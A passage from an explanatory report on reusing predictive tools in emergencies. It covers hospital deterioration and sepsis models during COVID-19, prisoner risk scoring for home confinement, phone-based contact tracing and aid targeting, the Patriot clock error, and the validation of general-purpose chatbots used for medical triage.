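Cummings and colleagues tested a lower threshold, 64.8, on 607 COVID-19 stays at Michigan, over a period that included the one covered by the earlier study. By their figures, the index flagged 56 of the 125 patients who got worse and raised 40 false alarms. Sensitivity was 45%, only slightly higher than at the 68.8 threshold, and positive predictive value was 58%, compared with 74%. Part of the difference in predictive value reflects the smaller share of patients who got worse in the later group.

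The original positive predictive value of 74% was also high partly because so many of the patients studied got worse. On an ordinary ward where 4.2% of patients get worse, an alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 25%.

Singh and colleagues also examined low scores. Among patients who had stayed in hospital for at least 48 hours without getting worse and whose score had never exceeded 37.9, 90% remained free of the bad outcomes for the rest of their stay. A hospital short of beds might find that useful for choosing whom to review for discharge, but it would be a poor rule for sending people home unexamined, since one in ten still got worse.

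### A sepsis alert whose patients changed

In 2020, hospitals kept using the Epic Sepsis Model for its original purpose of warning about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their mix of patients changed, so this is a case of drift rather than repurposing.

At Michigan, nurses complained that the model was sending too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the volume of alerts matched the complaints. They counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, using the same threshold and at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the counts by the date of each hospital's first local COVID-19 case.

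From three weeks before that date to three weeks after it, the hospitals' combined number of inpatients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later, daily alerts reached 1,504. The share of patients with an alert rose at most of the larger hospitals, but changes at smaller ones were mixed.

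Cancelled operations explain some of the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts. If the hospitals had only lost 3,525 patients who never triggered alerts, the original 953 daily alerts would have covered about 14% of those who remained. The share actually rose to 21%, which took about 410 more alerts a day, so the remaining and newly admitted patients must have triggered alerts more often.

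Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures cannot show whether the additional alerts were wrong. The model might have misclassified COVID-19 as sepsis, or it might have correctly detected that many more patients were dangerously ill. The team points out that even correct alerts could have caused problems. They disrupt wards that lack the staff to answer them, and many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so it may be wrong for a virus.

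The model also performed poorly in general use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate Michigan test on 38,455 general admissions. At the threshold used in the alert count, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, meaning about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63 in that test and 0.65 when pooled across three studies, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. By pausing the alerts, Michigan therefore gave up a warning that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in ordinary use, though nobody has shown how many it was catching in April 2020.

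### Tools that carried over

A model built before a new disease appears may still rank patients with that disease well by risk. Cummings and colleagues at Michigan had built their own model, PICTURE, from records of 131,546 hospital stays between 2014 and 2018. It combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. For the pandemic, they retrained it on the same records, none of which came from COVID-19 patients, to predict intensive care, mechanical ventilation and death, the outcomes that mattered most for COVID-19.

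They compared PICTURE with the Deterioration Index and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a British point score that nurses can work out from a patient's vital signs. One test group had 21,740 stays from 2019, of which 4.2% ended in one of the bad outcomes. The other had the 607 COVID-19 stays, of which 20.6% did. The AUCs, calculated from each patient's highest score before getting worse or leaving, were:

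| Score | Patients in 2019 | COVID-19 patients in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| PICTURE | 0.859 | 0.895 |
| Deterioration Index | 0.803 | 0.802 |
| NEWS | 0.797 | 0.773 |

PICTURE ranked COVID-19 patients by risk at least as well as it ranked other patients, and the index ranked both groups about equally well. The low sensitivity that Singh and colleagues found therefore probably wasn't caused by the new disease. A hospital that had tested the index as an alarm in 2019 might have found similarly low sensitivity.

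PICTURE's advantage was large enough to matter on a ward. At thresholds that gave both tools a positive predictive value of 58%, PICTURE flagged about 99 of the 125 patients who got worse, and the index flagged 56. However, the team found PICTURE's matching threshold from the COVID-19 patients' outcomes, so a hospital in March 2020 could not have known where to set it. Neither tool's score was a calibrated probability, so staff also couldn't read a patient's risk directly from the score.

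Two features of PICTURE may have helped it transfer to COVID-19 patients. The team left out most information about treatment, because patterns of care change between diseases and hospitals. They also filled in missing measurements in a way meant to keep the model from basing its predictions on which tests doctors chose to order. That left mostly physiological measurements, and fast breathing and low oxygen are dangerous in many diseases. When the team analyzed individual predictions, they found that these breathing measures had more influence for COVID-19 patients than for patients from 2019.

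This evidence is encouraging, but the developers tested PICTURE at the hospital where they had built it. The patients had a new disease, but the record system, the laboratories and many of the staff's habits presumably stayed much the same. At a different hospital, those would have differed too.

The index's performance can depend on the setting. When the Kaiser Permanente team used it to predict which COVID-19 patients would get worse within 72 hours, its AUC was 0.70. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* (Mu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) compared the index with models that also used X-rays. Patel and colleagues report an AUC of 0.63 for the index in that study's 500 COVID-19 patients. The studies' methods differed somewhat. For example, the Kaiser team counted high-flow oxygen as a bad outcome, and Mu and colleagues used the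 highest score in each four-hour period, whereas Cummings and colleagues used the highest score from the whole stay. Even so, a hospital that had read only the Michigan studies would have expected the index to rank patients better than it did elsewhere.

Patel and colleagues rate the Michigan studies as prone to selection bias because the studies included only COVID-19 patients. That is a fair objection to using them as evidence about inpatients in general, but COVID-19 patients are the right group to test when a hospital is deciding whether to trust the index on them.

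### Tuberculosis software for X-rays

Developers of imaging software could adapt an old tool by training it on images of the new disease. In 2020, developers adapted CAD4TB and qXR, two commercial programs that detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, for COVID-19. Murphy, Smits and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*, tested the version based on CAD4TB on 454 X-rays from a Dutch hospital that had supplied none of the training images. The adapted program had an AUC of 0.81 and performed about as well as six radiologists who read the same X-rays.

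That figure is more believable than the near-perfect ones many teams reported in 2020, because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospital. The program could not separate them by recognising where an image came from, as the network that DeGrave and colleagues studied had done. But the adapted program had been trained on X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Its result supports retraining a related tool once such images exist, but is little evidence of how the original tuberculosis reader would have performed in the first days of the outbreak.

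### A point score for rationing ventilators

Hospitals also planned for ventilator shortages. Healio's *SOFA score inadequate for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) cites a survey that found 26 different triage policies in US hospitals, 20 of which used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). SOFA is a point score, not AI. A clinician grades six organ systems, giving more points for worse function, and adds up the points, to a maximum of 24. The policies applied this existing score to a new decision, and a machine-learning model used that way would have the same problems.

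The policies aimed to give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive in the short term. *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality* (Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SOFA could identify them by looking back at patients who had needed ventilators. The study included 675 patients in 18 US intensive care units between March and August 2020, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The team scored each patient on the worst values from the 48 hours before intubation. Nearly three-quarters of the patients died or left for hospice care.

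ContagionLive's *SOFA score insufficient for predicting COVID-19 mortality before intubation* reports that the score distinguished patients who survived from those who died too poorly for the team to accept it for ventilator triage. The team offered several reasons. Few of these patients had total scores of 0 to 2, the group whose survival is easiest to predict, and the scores varied less than in other populations. Everyone in the study also had respiratory failure, the main cause of death from COVID-19. SOFA gives the lungs at most 4 of its 24 points, so a patient could be close to death from lung failure alone and still have a low total.

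A triage committee compares these patients with one another, so it has no easy comparisons to make, as in the field hospital that admits only people who are short of breath.

The records also could not show how much ventilators helped, because all 675 patients received one. A committee trying to save the most lives would want to know who would survive with a ventilator and who would survive without one, because the benefit is the difference between the two. A more accurate forecast of death among ventilated patients would not show who would survive without a ventilator.

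### Building new models instead

Many researchers instead developed new models using data from COVID-19 patients, but most of the early results were unreliable. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) began reviewing these models in March 2020 in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* and updated the review until July 2022. They judged most of the studies poorly reported and at high risk of bias, so the published accuracy was probably too optimistic. Cummings and colleagues describe an early review in which all 16 models for predicting deterioration had a high or unclear risk of bias, mostly because developers had chosen unrepresentative patients for comparison. Many teams also had data on few patients, and a model fitted to a small dataset can learn chance patterns in it.

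Imaging models did no better. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) examined 62 papers that had passed a basic quality check, all on models that used chest X-rays or CT scans, and found none of the models fit for clinical use.

*Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* tested how published models perform on new patients, which reviews of methods can't show. The researchers rebuilt 22 models and ran them on 411 people in hospital with COVID-19. The best new model predicted deterioration within 14 days with an AUC of 0.78. NEWS2, the updated version of the older British point score, also reached 0.78 for deterioration within a day. A patient's oxygen level on arrival, used alone, predicted deterioration with an AUC of 0.76, and age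 alone predicted death with the same AUC.

NEJM Journal Watch describes a much larger test in Paris of 32 scores, 23 made for COVID-19 and 9 older ones, on 14,343 patients at 39 hospitals. None predicted death, or the combination of death and intensive care, with high accuracy. Models made for COVID-19 were therefore not guaranteed to work better than older scores, and in the test on 411 patients they barely beat a single reading from a fingertip sensor.

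Some new models did hold up, including M-CURES, which was developed at Michigan. According to Mu and colleagues, it uses eight variables, including age, breathing rate and several measures of oxygen. Its AUC was 0.80 on held-out patients at Michigan and between 0.77 and 0.84 at 12 other medical centres. In Britain, *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* (Gupta, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) drew on 74,944 patients from 260 hospitals, which largely removed the problem of small samples. It appeared in April 2021, a year after the first wave.

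A Kaiser Permanente team kept the Deterioration Index and added five other predictors, including the exact oxygen level, the rate of oxygen flow and how quickly that flow was changing. The original index recorded only whether a patient was on oxygen, a coarse measure for a disease that attacks the lungs. On 4,545 later hospitalisations, the combined model had an AUC of 0.83, while the index alone had 0.70. The combined model placed 12% of patients in a high-risk group at some point, and about half of those got worse within 72 hours, compared with 1.2% of the low-risk group.

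To get this improvement, the team trained and adjusted the model on 2,309 local hospitalisations from May to early July 2020. They excluded the first weeks of the pandemic because treatment was changing too fast. The model still performed well in 10,990 patients from August 2021 to February 2022, after new variants had spread. Nobody had tested it outside Kaiser when the paper appeared. Smit and colleagues (2022), who built another warning model for COVID-19 patients, also saw potential in models for specific groups of patients but called for independent tests of their own model.

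### Later comparisons of warning scores

Since the first wave, researchers have compared warning scores on far more patients. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) checked more than five million predictions of the Deterioration Index for 13,737 patients in Minnesota. The index ranked individual readings acceptably but whole hospital stays poorly. It also did worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. Singh and colleagues had found no difference by race at Michigan, but their 392 hospitalisations were too few to show much about small groups.

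The largest comparison, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), tested three commercial AI scores and three simple point scores on the same 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between March 2019 and November 2023. An AI score called eCART did best, with an AUC of 0.895. NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand, reached 0.829 and outperformed the Deterioration Index, one of the most widely available AI products, which reached 0.808.

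At a threshold for high risk, eCART flagged 12.9% of stays and caught 76% of the patients who got worse. NEWS flagged 14.2% and caught 67%, and the index flagged 10.5% and caught 54%. The median warning time was eleven hours for eCART, eight for NEWS and one for the index. The Michigan study measured 24 hours for the index, but the two studies counted differently. Edelson and colleagues gave every missed case a warning time of zero, which lowered the index's median because it missed nearly half of the patients who got worse. The Michigan figure included only patients who crossed the threshold.

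Two of the Yale researchers hold patents on eCART, and one has a financial interest in the company that sells it. The team also calculated eCART and NEWS from the records afterwards, whereas staff could see the index during care, and their response to it may have changed the outcomes. The result for NEWS is harder to attribute to commercial interest because that score is free to use. However, the index did slightly better than NEWS in Michigan's comparison, so the ranking may depend on the hospital and on how researchers define deterioration. The Yale study spans the pandemic but gives no separate result for COVID-19 patients.

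Point scores can also fail badly when they lack the right input. *Assessment of the performance of early warning scores in patients with COVID-19* (Bartolomeu, Piacezzi and colleagues, 2025) tested four scores on 356 patients who came to a São Paulo emergency service between April and August 2020. About half of the patients later went to intensive care. The Modified Early Warning Score, which does not include oxygen level, identified 21% of them. It cannot detect the dangerously low oxygen that some COVID-19 patients have while their other vital signs stay nearly normal. NEWS2 does include oxygen and identified 89%, but its specificity was 27%. It rated 288 of the 356 patients as high risk, too many to help a crowded department decide whom to see first.

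Patel and colleagues pooled the independent tests of Epic's tools published up to August 2025. The Deterioration Index had an average AUC of 0.79, close to the company's own figure of 0.80, but results for individual hospitals and patient groups ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single study. Even without a new disease, then, a tool's average performance across many hospitals is a poor guide to its performance at any one of them.

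Hospitals can fit the second version of Epic's sepsis model to their own patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to do so. By comparison, Michigan's study of the Deterioration Index had 392 eligible COVID-19 hospitalisations from the first ten weeks.

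## What happened when governments reused tools in other emergencies?

Good evidence is scarcer outside hospitals, but four cases are fairly well documented: a prison risk score, a phone-tracking system, a cash aid scheme and a missile defence battery. The battery ran on conventional software rather than AI, but investigators worked out its failure to a fraction of a second.

### A reoffending score used for home confinement

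The First Step Act, a 2018 US law, aims to reduce reoffending by directing federal prisoners to courses and other services, according to *Predicting Recidivism* by the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. The institute's consultants built the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN) for the programme. One PATTERN score predicts whether a person will be arrested or returned to federal custody within three years of release, and another predicts an arrest for violence. The scores place each prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high risk category, which affects how much credit towards early release the prisoner can earn.

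The Bureau of Prisons began scoring prisoners with PATTERN in late January 2020. On 26 March, Attorney General William Barr told it to move suitable prisoners into home confinement to protect them from COVID-19. His memo, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), denied priority to anyone whose PATTERN score was above minimum. It also listed age, medical vulnerability, conduct, offence and release plans as factors to consider, and it required medical staff to compare the risk of infection in prison with the risk at home. A second memo in April (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020) extended the review to all at-risk prisoners but kept the same factors.

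Civil rights groups objected at once in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr*, pointing out that PATTERN was not intended for deciding on home confinement in a health emergency. That decision depended on how likely a prisoner was to become seriously ill in prison, and on how much danger he would pose at home, under location monitoring, for the rest of his sentence. PATTERN predicts neither, so this was a target mismatch. Its 15 items cover matters such as age, criminal record, misconduct and completed courses, and none concerns health.

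The risk score does favour older prisoners, who were also more vulnerable to the virus. In the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), a man under 26 gets 35 points for age and a man over 60 gets none. But a hypothetical 62-year-old with a school diploma, an untreated drug problem, no completed courses and four criminal history points would have a general score of 14, and the limit for minimum risk is 11. The score doesn't account for health, so he would exceed the limit even if his lungs were failing. The memo let officials consider his lungs separately, but only after he had lost priority because of his score.

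PATTERN works fairly well for its original purpose. The 2021 review reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for prisoners' last scores before release. Among men in the minimum category for violence, about 1.4% were arrested for violence within three years, compared with about 9% in the low category. Whether a 9% risk over three years of freedom justifies keeping someone in a prison with an outbreak is a policy question that can't be settled by measuring how well the tool predicts.

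The review also found mistakes in how the tool had been built and applied. When the reviewers corrected errors in the development data, 37 of 60 scoring weights changed, and about one prisoner in ten moved to a different category. Staff filled in the forms by hand, and in November 2020 the category they recorded for more than 20% of prisoners differed from the one a computer calculated from the same records. Such errors can change the outcome of a rule that depends on a single category boundary.

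Two days after Barr's first memo, The Marshall Project's *How Bill Barr's COVID-19 Prisoner Release Plan Could Favor White People* (2020) warned that the minimum-score rule might create racial disparities. The 2021 review tested whether people of different races with the same score reoffended at the same rate, and found significant differences in 28 of 48 tests. The general score overpredicted reoffending by Black women by 6 to 7% relative to white women, and underpredicted it for Native Americans by 12 to 15%. Some of the violence scores, however, underpredicted for Black men and women. These tests didn't measure how many people of each race lost a place in home confinement.

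The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. PATTERN's AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, and its general scores still overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. One possible cause is that PATTERN counts arrests, which depend partly on policing. The Bureau is working with the University of California, Berkeley, to find out whether it can use convictions instead.

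ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* reported that by 21 May 2020 the Bureau of Prisons had moved about 3,050 people home, or 1.8% of those under its supervision. About 20% had been in the minimum category under the rules published in 2019. ProPublica also found that the Bureau had lowered the highest violence score that counted as minimum risk for men from 21 to 6 without telling the public. A man convicted of fraud who scored 7 missed the new limit by one point. The Bureau's spokesman confirmed the change and said the 2019 rules were an interim version that the department had always meant to update.

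That reply has some merit. The Bureau had also changed the tool's items and weights, so a score of 21 may not mean the same thing on the old and new versions. The 2021 review says the share of prisoners in each category appeared to stay about the same. But prisoners and their lawyers couldn't check this at the time, because the new limits were in an unpublished draft.

It is also hard to tell how many people stayed in prison because of their score. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that staff at the Coleman prison complex in Florida had reviewed 919 prisoners and refused 623. The reasons included violent or sexual offences, pending claims by other authorities and the PATTERN score, but the published total is not broken down by reason.

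The Bureau later automated the scoring, and the department adopted a corrected version of PATTERN in April 2022 with new category limits. The Bureau also studied the people it had sent home under the CARES Act, the pandemic law that allowed longer home confinement. Gwinn (2024), in *CARES Act*, found that they did not appear to reoffend more than similar people in home confinement. The title of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' press release about the study, *CARES Act Shows Promise in Reducing Recidivism* (2024), is more optimistic than the finding supports. The study also does not show that the minimum-score rule was necessary. The rule kept most higher-scoring prisoners out of the group that went home, so the Bureau could not observe how they would have behaved there.

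### Counter-terrorism phone tracking used for contact tracing

Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, locates mobile phones to counter terrorism. In March 2020, confirmed COVID-19 cases in Israel rose from half a dozen to 178 within two weeks, and the government assigned the agency to trace infected people's movements (Cahane, 2021, *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem*). The Health Ministry sent it the names, identity numbers and contact details of people who had tested positive. The agency then had to reconstruct each patient's movements over the previous 10 to 14 days and find everyone who had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of the patient. The ministry texted those people to tell them to quarantine.

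The State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, an audit from October 2020, compared the security service's phone tracking with investigators who questioned patients. By 3 August, the service had examined the contacts of 43,250 patients and identified 499,577 people, about 12 per patient. Of these, 17,719 (3.5%) tested positive, compared with about 24% of contacts found by questioning. Phone tracking put about 28 people in quarantine for each infected person it found, compared with about four for questioning.

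The published audit doesn't give the system's accuracy in metres, because a parliamentary subcommittee withheld parts of it on national security grounds. Suppose, for illustration, that the system locates a phone to within 50 metres. This is accurate enough to show that a suspect visited a particular village, and investigators can look for other evidence before they arrest him. But a circle with a radius of 50 metres has 625 times the area of one with a radius of two metres. If people are spread evenly, for each person within two metres of the patient there are about 600 others whom the location alone can't rule out. The 15-minute rule excludes passers-by, but not the family upstairs or the customers in the café next door.

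The Shin Bet must have filtered its matches much more than this, since it named only about 12 contacts per patient. Still, the Comptroller concluded that the agency's tools did not let it fully carry out the task.

The gap between 3.5% and 24% probably overstates the location error. Even a perfect two-metre detector would flag many people who had escaped infection, and questioning tends to find relatives, who spend far longer with the patient than strangers do. The Health Ministry's own contact tracing was more precise, but it was also slow and incomplete. The Comptroller's office audited a sample of 76 investigations, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Comptroller*. Of these, 22 covered only the patient's family, and nearly two-thirds began four days after the positive test, although investigators get the best results within one or two days.

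Phone tracking found 394,701 exposed people, about three times as many as the 132,762 found by investigators, according to the Comptroller's figures in Israel Hayom (2020). But if the two percentages apply to these totals, investigators found about 32,000 infected people and phone tracking found about 14,000. The two groups probably overlapped, and the records don't show how many infected people only phone tracking would have found.

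The Shin Bet replied that the share of its contacts who tested positive had risen to about 4.6%. The Health Ministry calculated 7.3% for the second period of tracking, which began in July, after adjusting for relatives and duplicate entries. Even at that rate, about 14 people were quarantined for each infected one. The Shin Bet also estimated that it had located 40 to 60% of the patients who were not relatives of another patient.

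The audit's published recommendations were milder than the Jerusalem Post's headline, *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens*. The Comptroller asked ministers to weigh the system's limited effectiveness against the loss of privacy and, if they kept it, to combine it with thorough questioning. He also wanted the ministry to reword its text messages to describe the location findings more precisely. He wanted the Shin Bet to use appeals from the public to look for faults in its tools.

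The law governing the second period required the government to offer a civilian alternative, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021). The ministry had a phone app, but in one week that summer more people removed it (74,000) than downloaded it (71,600). In a follow-up audit, the State Comptroller of Israel (2021) reported that investigators or phone tracking had identified 48% of 598,207 confirmed cases as contacts before they tested positive. Ynet reported that when the government planned to bring back phone tracking about a year after the first audit, the Comptroller objected and again cited the 3.5% figure.

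### Phone records used to target cash aid

When Togo locked down in April 2020, it had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. The government therefore used the electoral roll, which listed each voter's home and occupation, for its emergency cash programme, Novissi. It first paid about 510,000 people in and around the capital who had declared an informal occupation. That rule suited a programme for city workers who had lost their income in the lockdown. Later that year, the government wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, and had money for 29% of the people there.

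Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped Togo's government choose who would receive cash aid. Phone companies keep records of calls, texts and other activity to run their networks. In September 2020, the team surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers about their possessions and living conditions and used the answers to estimate how poor each one was. They then trained a model to predict that estimate from the subscriber's phone records, and the government used the model's predictions for other subscribers to decide who could receive money. Unlike the Bureau of Prisons, which reused a finished score, the government reused only data, and the team fitted a new model to the people and the decision at hand.

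They compared it with other methods Togo could have used. The exclusion error is the share of the poorest 29% that a method misses.

| Method in the 100 poorest cantons | AUC | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 0.70 | 53% |
| Poorest occupations | 0.61 | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 0.64 | 61% |
| Poorest cantons | 0.59 | 67% |
| Lowest spending on phone calls and texts | 0.57 | 68% |
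| Random choice | 0.50 | 70% |
| Original rule, informal occupations | 0.45 | 78% |

The phone model reached only 47 of every 100 people in the poorest group, but it did better than every other available method. Extending the government's original rule would have reached 22 and done worse than a lottery. Because the number of payments was fixed, each poor person a method missed also meant a payment to someone less poor.

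In a simulated national programme, the phone model missed 50% of the poorest 29%. Paying only agricultural workers, the poorest occupation, missed slightly fewer people (48%), and applying a perfectly calibrated formula to a full register of household characteristics missed 37%. But Togo could not have built such a register during the pandemic, and a real formula would become less accurate as it aged.

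The survey used for the 100 cantons did not measure household spending, so the team trained and tested the model against a poverty estimate that captures about 48% of the variation in spending. The true errors could therefore differ from the reported ones. The survey also covered only people who used phones. In rural Togo, 71% of men and 33% of women owned a phone in 2018–2019. Among the people it scored, the model was not systematically more likely to exclude women wrongly. But some barriers would have remained even with a better model. A woman without access to a phone could not receive the money at all, only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 28% of the people who tried never succeeded.

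The team also measured how quickly such a model goes out of date. When either the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, predictive accuracy fell by 4 to 6% and positive predictive value by 10 to 14%. These losses were nearly as large as the model's advantage over choosing by area. People's fortunes and phone use both change over 18 months. A government that reuses a model from one crisis in the next could lose most of the benefit unless it pays for a new survey.

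Aiken and colleagues helped design the programme they evaluated, so their study isn't an outside audit that the government had to answer. They see phone data as a quick supplement to household surveys and local knowledge, not a replacement, for crises in which the usual data are missing or old.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The US Army designed the Patriot air defence system to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe. These flew at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and the Army expected to run a battery for only a few hours in one place before moving it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used Patriots against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about 3,750 miles per hour, and generally kept the batteries in fixed positions. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for over 100 hours failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed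 28 American soldiers.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published its investigation as *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). After the radar first detected a missile, the computer predicted where it would be next, and the radar examined only that small region, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds with only 24 binary digits of precision.

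Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains the arithmetic. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimals, so the stored value was slightly too small. The error was one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, it came to

360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A Scud at 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, would travel about 575 metres in that time. GAO gives a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. By GAO's figures, the radar would lose a Scud after running for roughly 20 hours, when the shift reached about 137 metres.

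GAO describes the shift as proportional to the target's speed and the system's running time. If that is right, the same fault would have been harmless in the original role. After four hours the clock error is about 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft at Mach 2 travels about nine metres in that time. Running the system 25 times as long against a target two and a half times as fast makes the shift about 60 times as large.

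According to Skeel, a wartime change to the software was a further cause, because it made a harmless rounding error dangerous. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are too small by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres. When programmers modified the software to cope with fast missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion but inserted it in only some of the half-dozen places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the whole error of 0.343 seconds remained.

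The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders had not, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot project officials told GAO that the radar can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. Since the shift grows steadily, it reaches that point after 20 hours, but the Army did not calculate this at the time.

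Army officials told GAO that they had thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for so long. They still corrected the software and released it on 16 February. Five days later they sent crews a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but they didn't say how long that was. Because of wartime transport delays, the new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

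A correct range gate would have given the battery a chance to fire, though it might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. Crews could have corrected the gate without new software by switching the system off and on again, which reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds.

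## What changes when the reused system is a general-purpose language model?

Each tool in the cases so far had a fixed job, so investigators could say how far a new use had moved from the old one. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI model that generates text and that its developer offers for many tasks rather than testing it for one specific use. People ask the same model to draft letters, write software and judge whether a chest pain needs an ambulance. Most of these tasks have no validated context to compare a new use with.

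### A use that the user creates

Suppose the invented hospital has no deterioration alert, and a doctor pastes patients' notes into a chatbot and asks which of them can safely go home. The doctor has chosen the population, the inputs, the outcome and the decision in a single message. The wording of that message (the prompt) is also part of the system, because different wording may produce a different answer. Nobody knows the sensitivity of this combination, and the developer could not have measured it, because it did not exist until the doctor typed the question.

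*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that evidence about narrow AI transferred better between settings than evidence about general-purpose models does. A narrow tool has a limited range of inputs and a fixed standard of success, so a result from one setting is informative about the same task in another. A general-purpose model's task varies, so the paper concludes that each deployment must generate its own evidence under operational conditions. This contrast is probably too sharp, because the Deterioration Index did the same task everywhere and its accuracy still varied between hospitals. But a hospital considering the index at least had a published figure to question.

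*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. It relies on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that claims about software safety are meaningless without the context in which the software operates. For many safety-critical settings, the paper recommends simpler models that engineers can analyse. This advice is hard to follow in the first week of a crisis, before anyone has built such a model. The argument also allows bounded uses. A hospital could fix one prompt, model version and patient group, write a validity case for that combination, and test it. The hospital would then have to produce evidence that the maker of a narrower tool might have supplied.

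### The argument from breadth

One reply is that a model trained on an enormous range of text is less likely to encounter unfamiliar inputs. The Deterioration Index uses a fixed list of measurements, whereas a language model can consider a symptom that isn't on any list.

A small British comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, gives this some support. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the health service's advice line, on the same written cases. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to an emergency department. The rule-based symptom checker missed one, a case of acute glaucoma, and suggested a call with a nurse instead. However, both chatbots rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was, while the checker classified it correctly. The study included only five emergencies, and the difference in how many were missed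 is a single case.

In the randomised trial *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants judged how urgent a case was before and after consulting either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5% with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8 to 54.2%). Both groups detected more emergencies afterwards, though neither gain was statistically significant. The difference came mainly from mild cases. The share of participants who correctly recognised that a patient could stay at home rose from 13 to 37% with Ada and fell from 16 to 8% with ChatGPT. In an epidemic, that error would crowd clinics with people who could have stayed at home.

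Broad training may help a model interpret an unusual case without giving it the right cutoffs between levels of urgency. Those cutoffs depend on the decision and the help available, so an institution has to set and test them for each use.

### The ChatGPT Health study

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health section of its chatbot, ChatGPT. More than 40 million people a day were already consulting ChatGPT for health advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). OpenAI said the new product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but also presented it as a way to advise people how urgently to see a clinician, which is a form of triage.

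*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the product between 9 and 11 January. Clinicians wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. The researchers ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion of the illness. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency.

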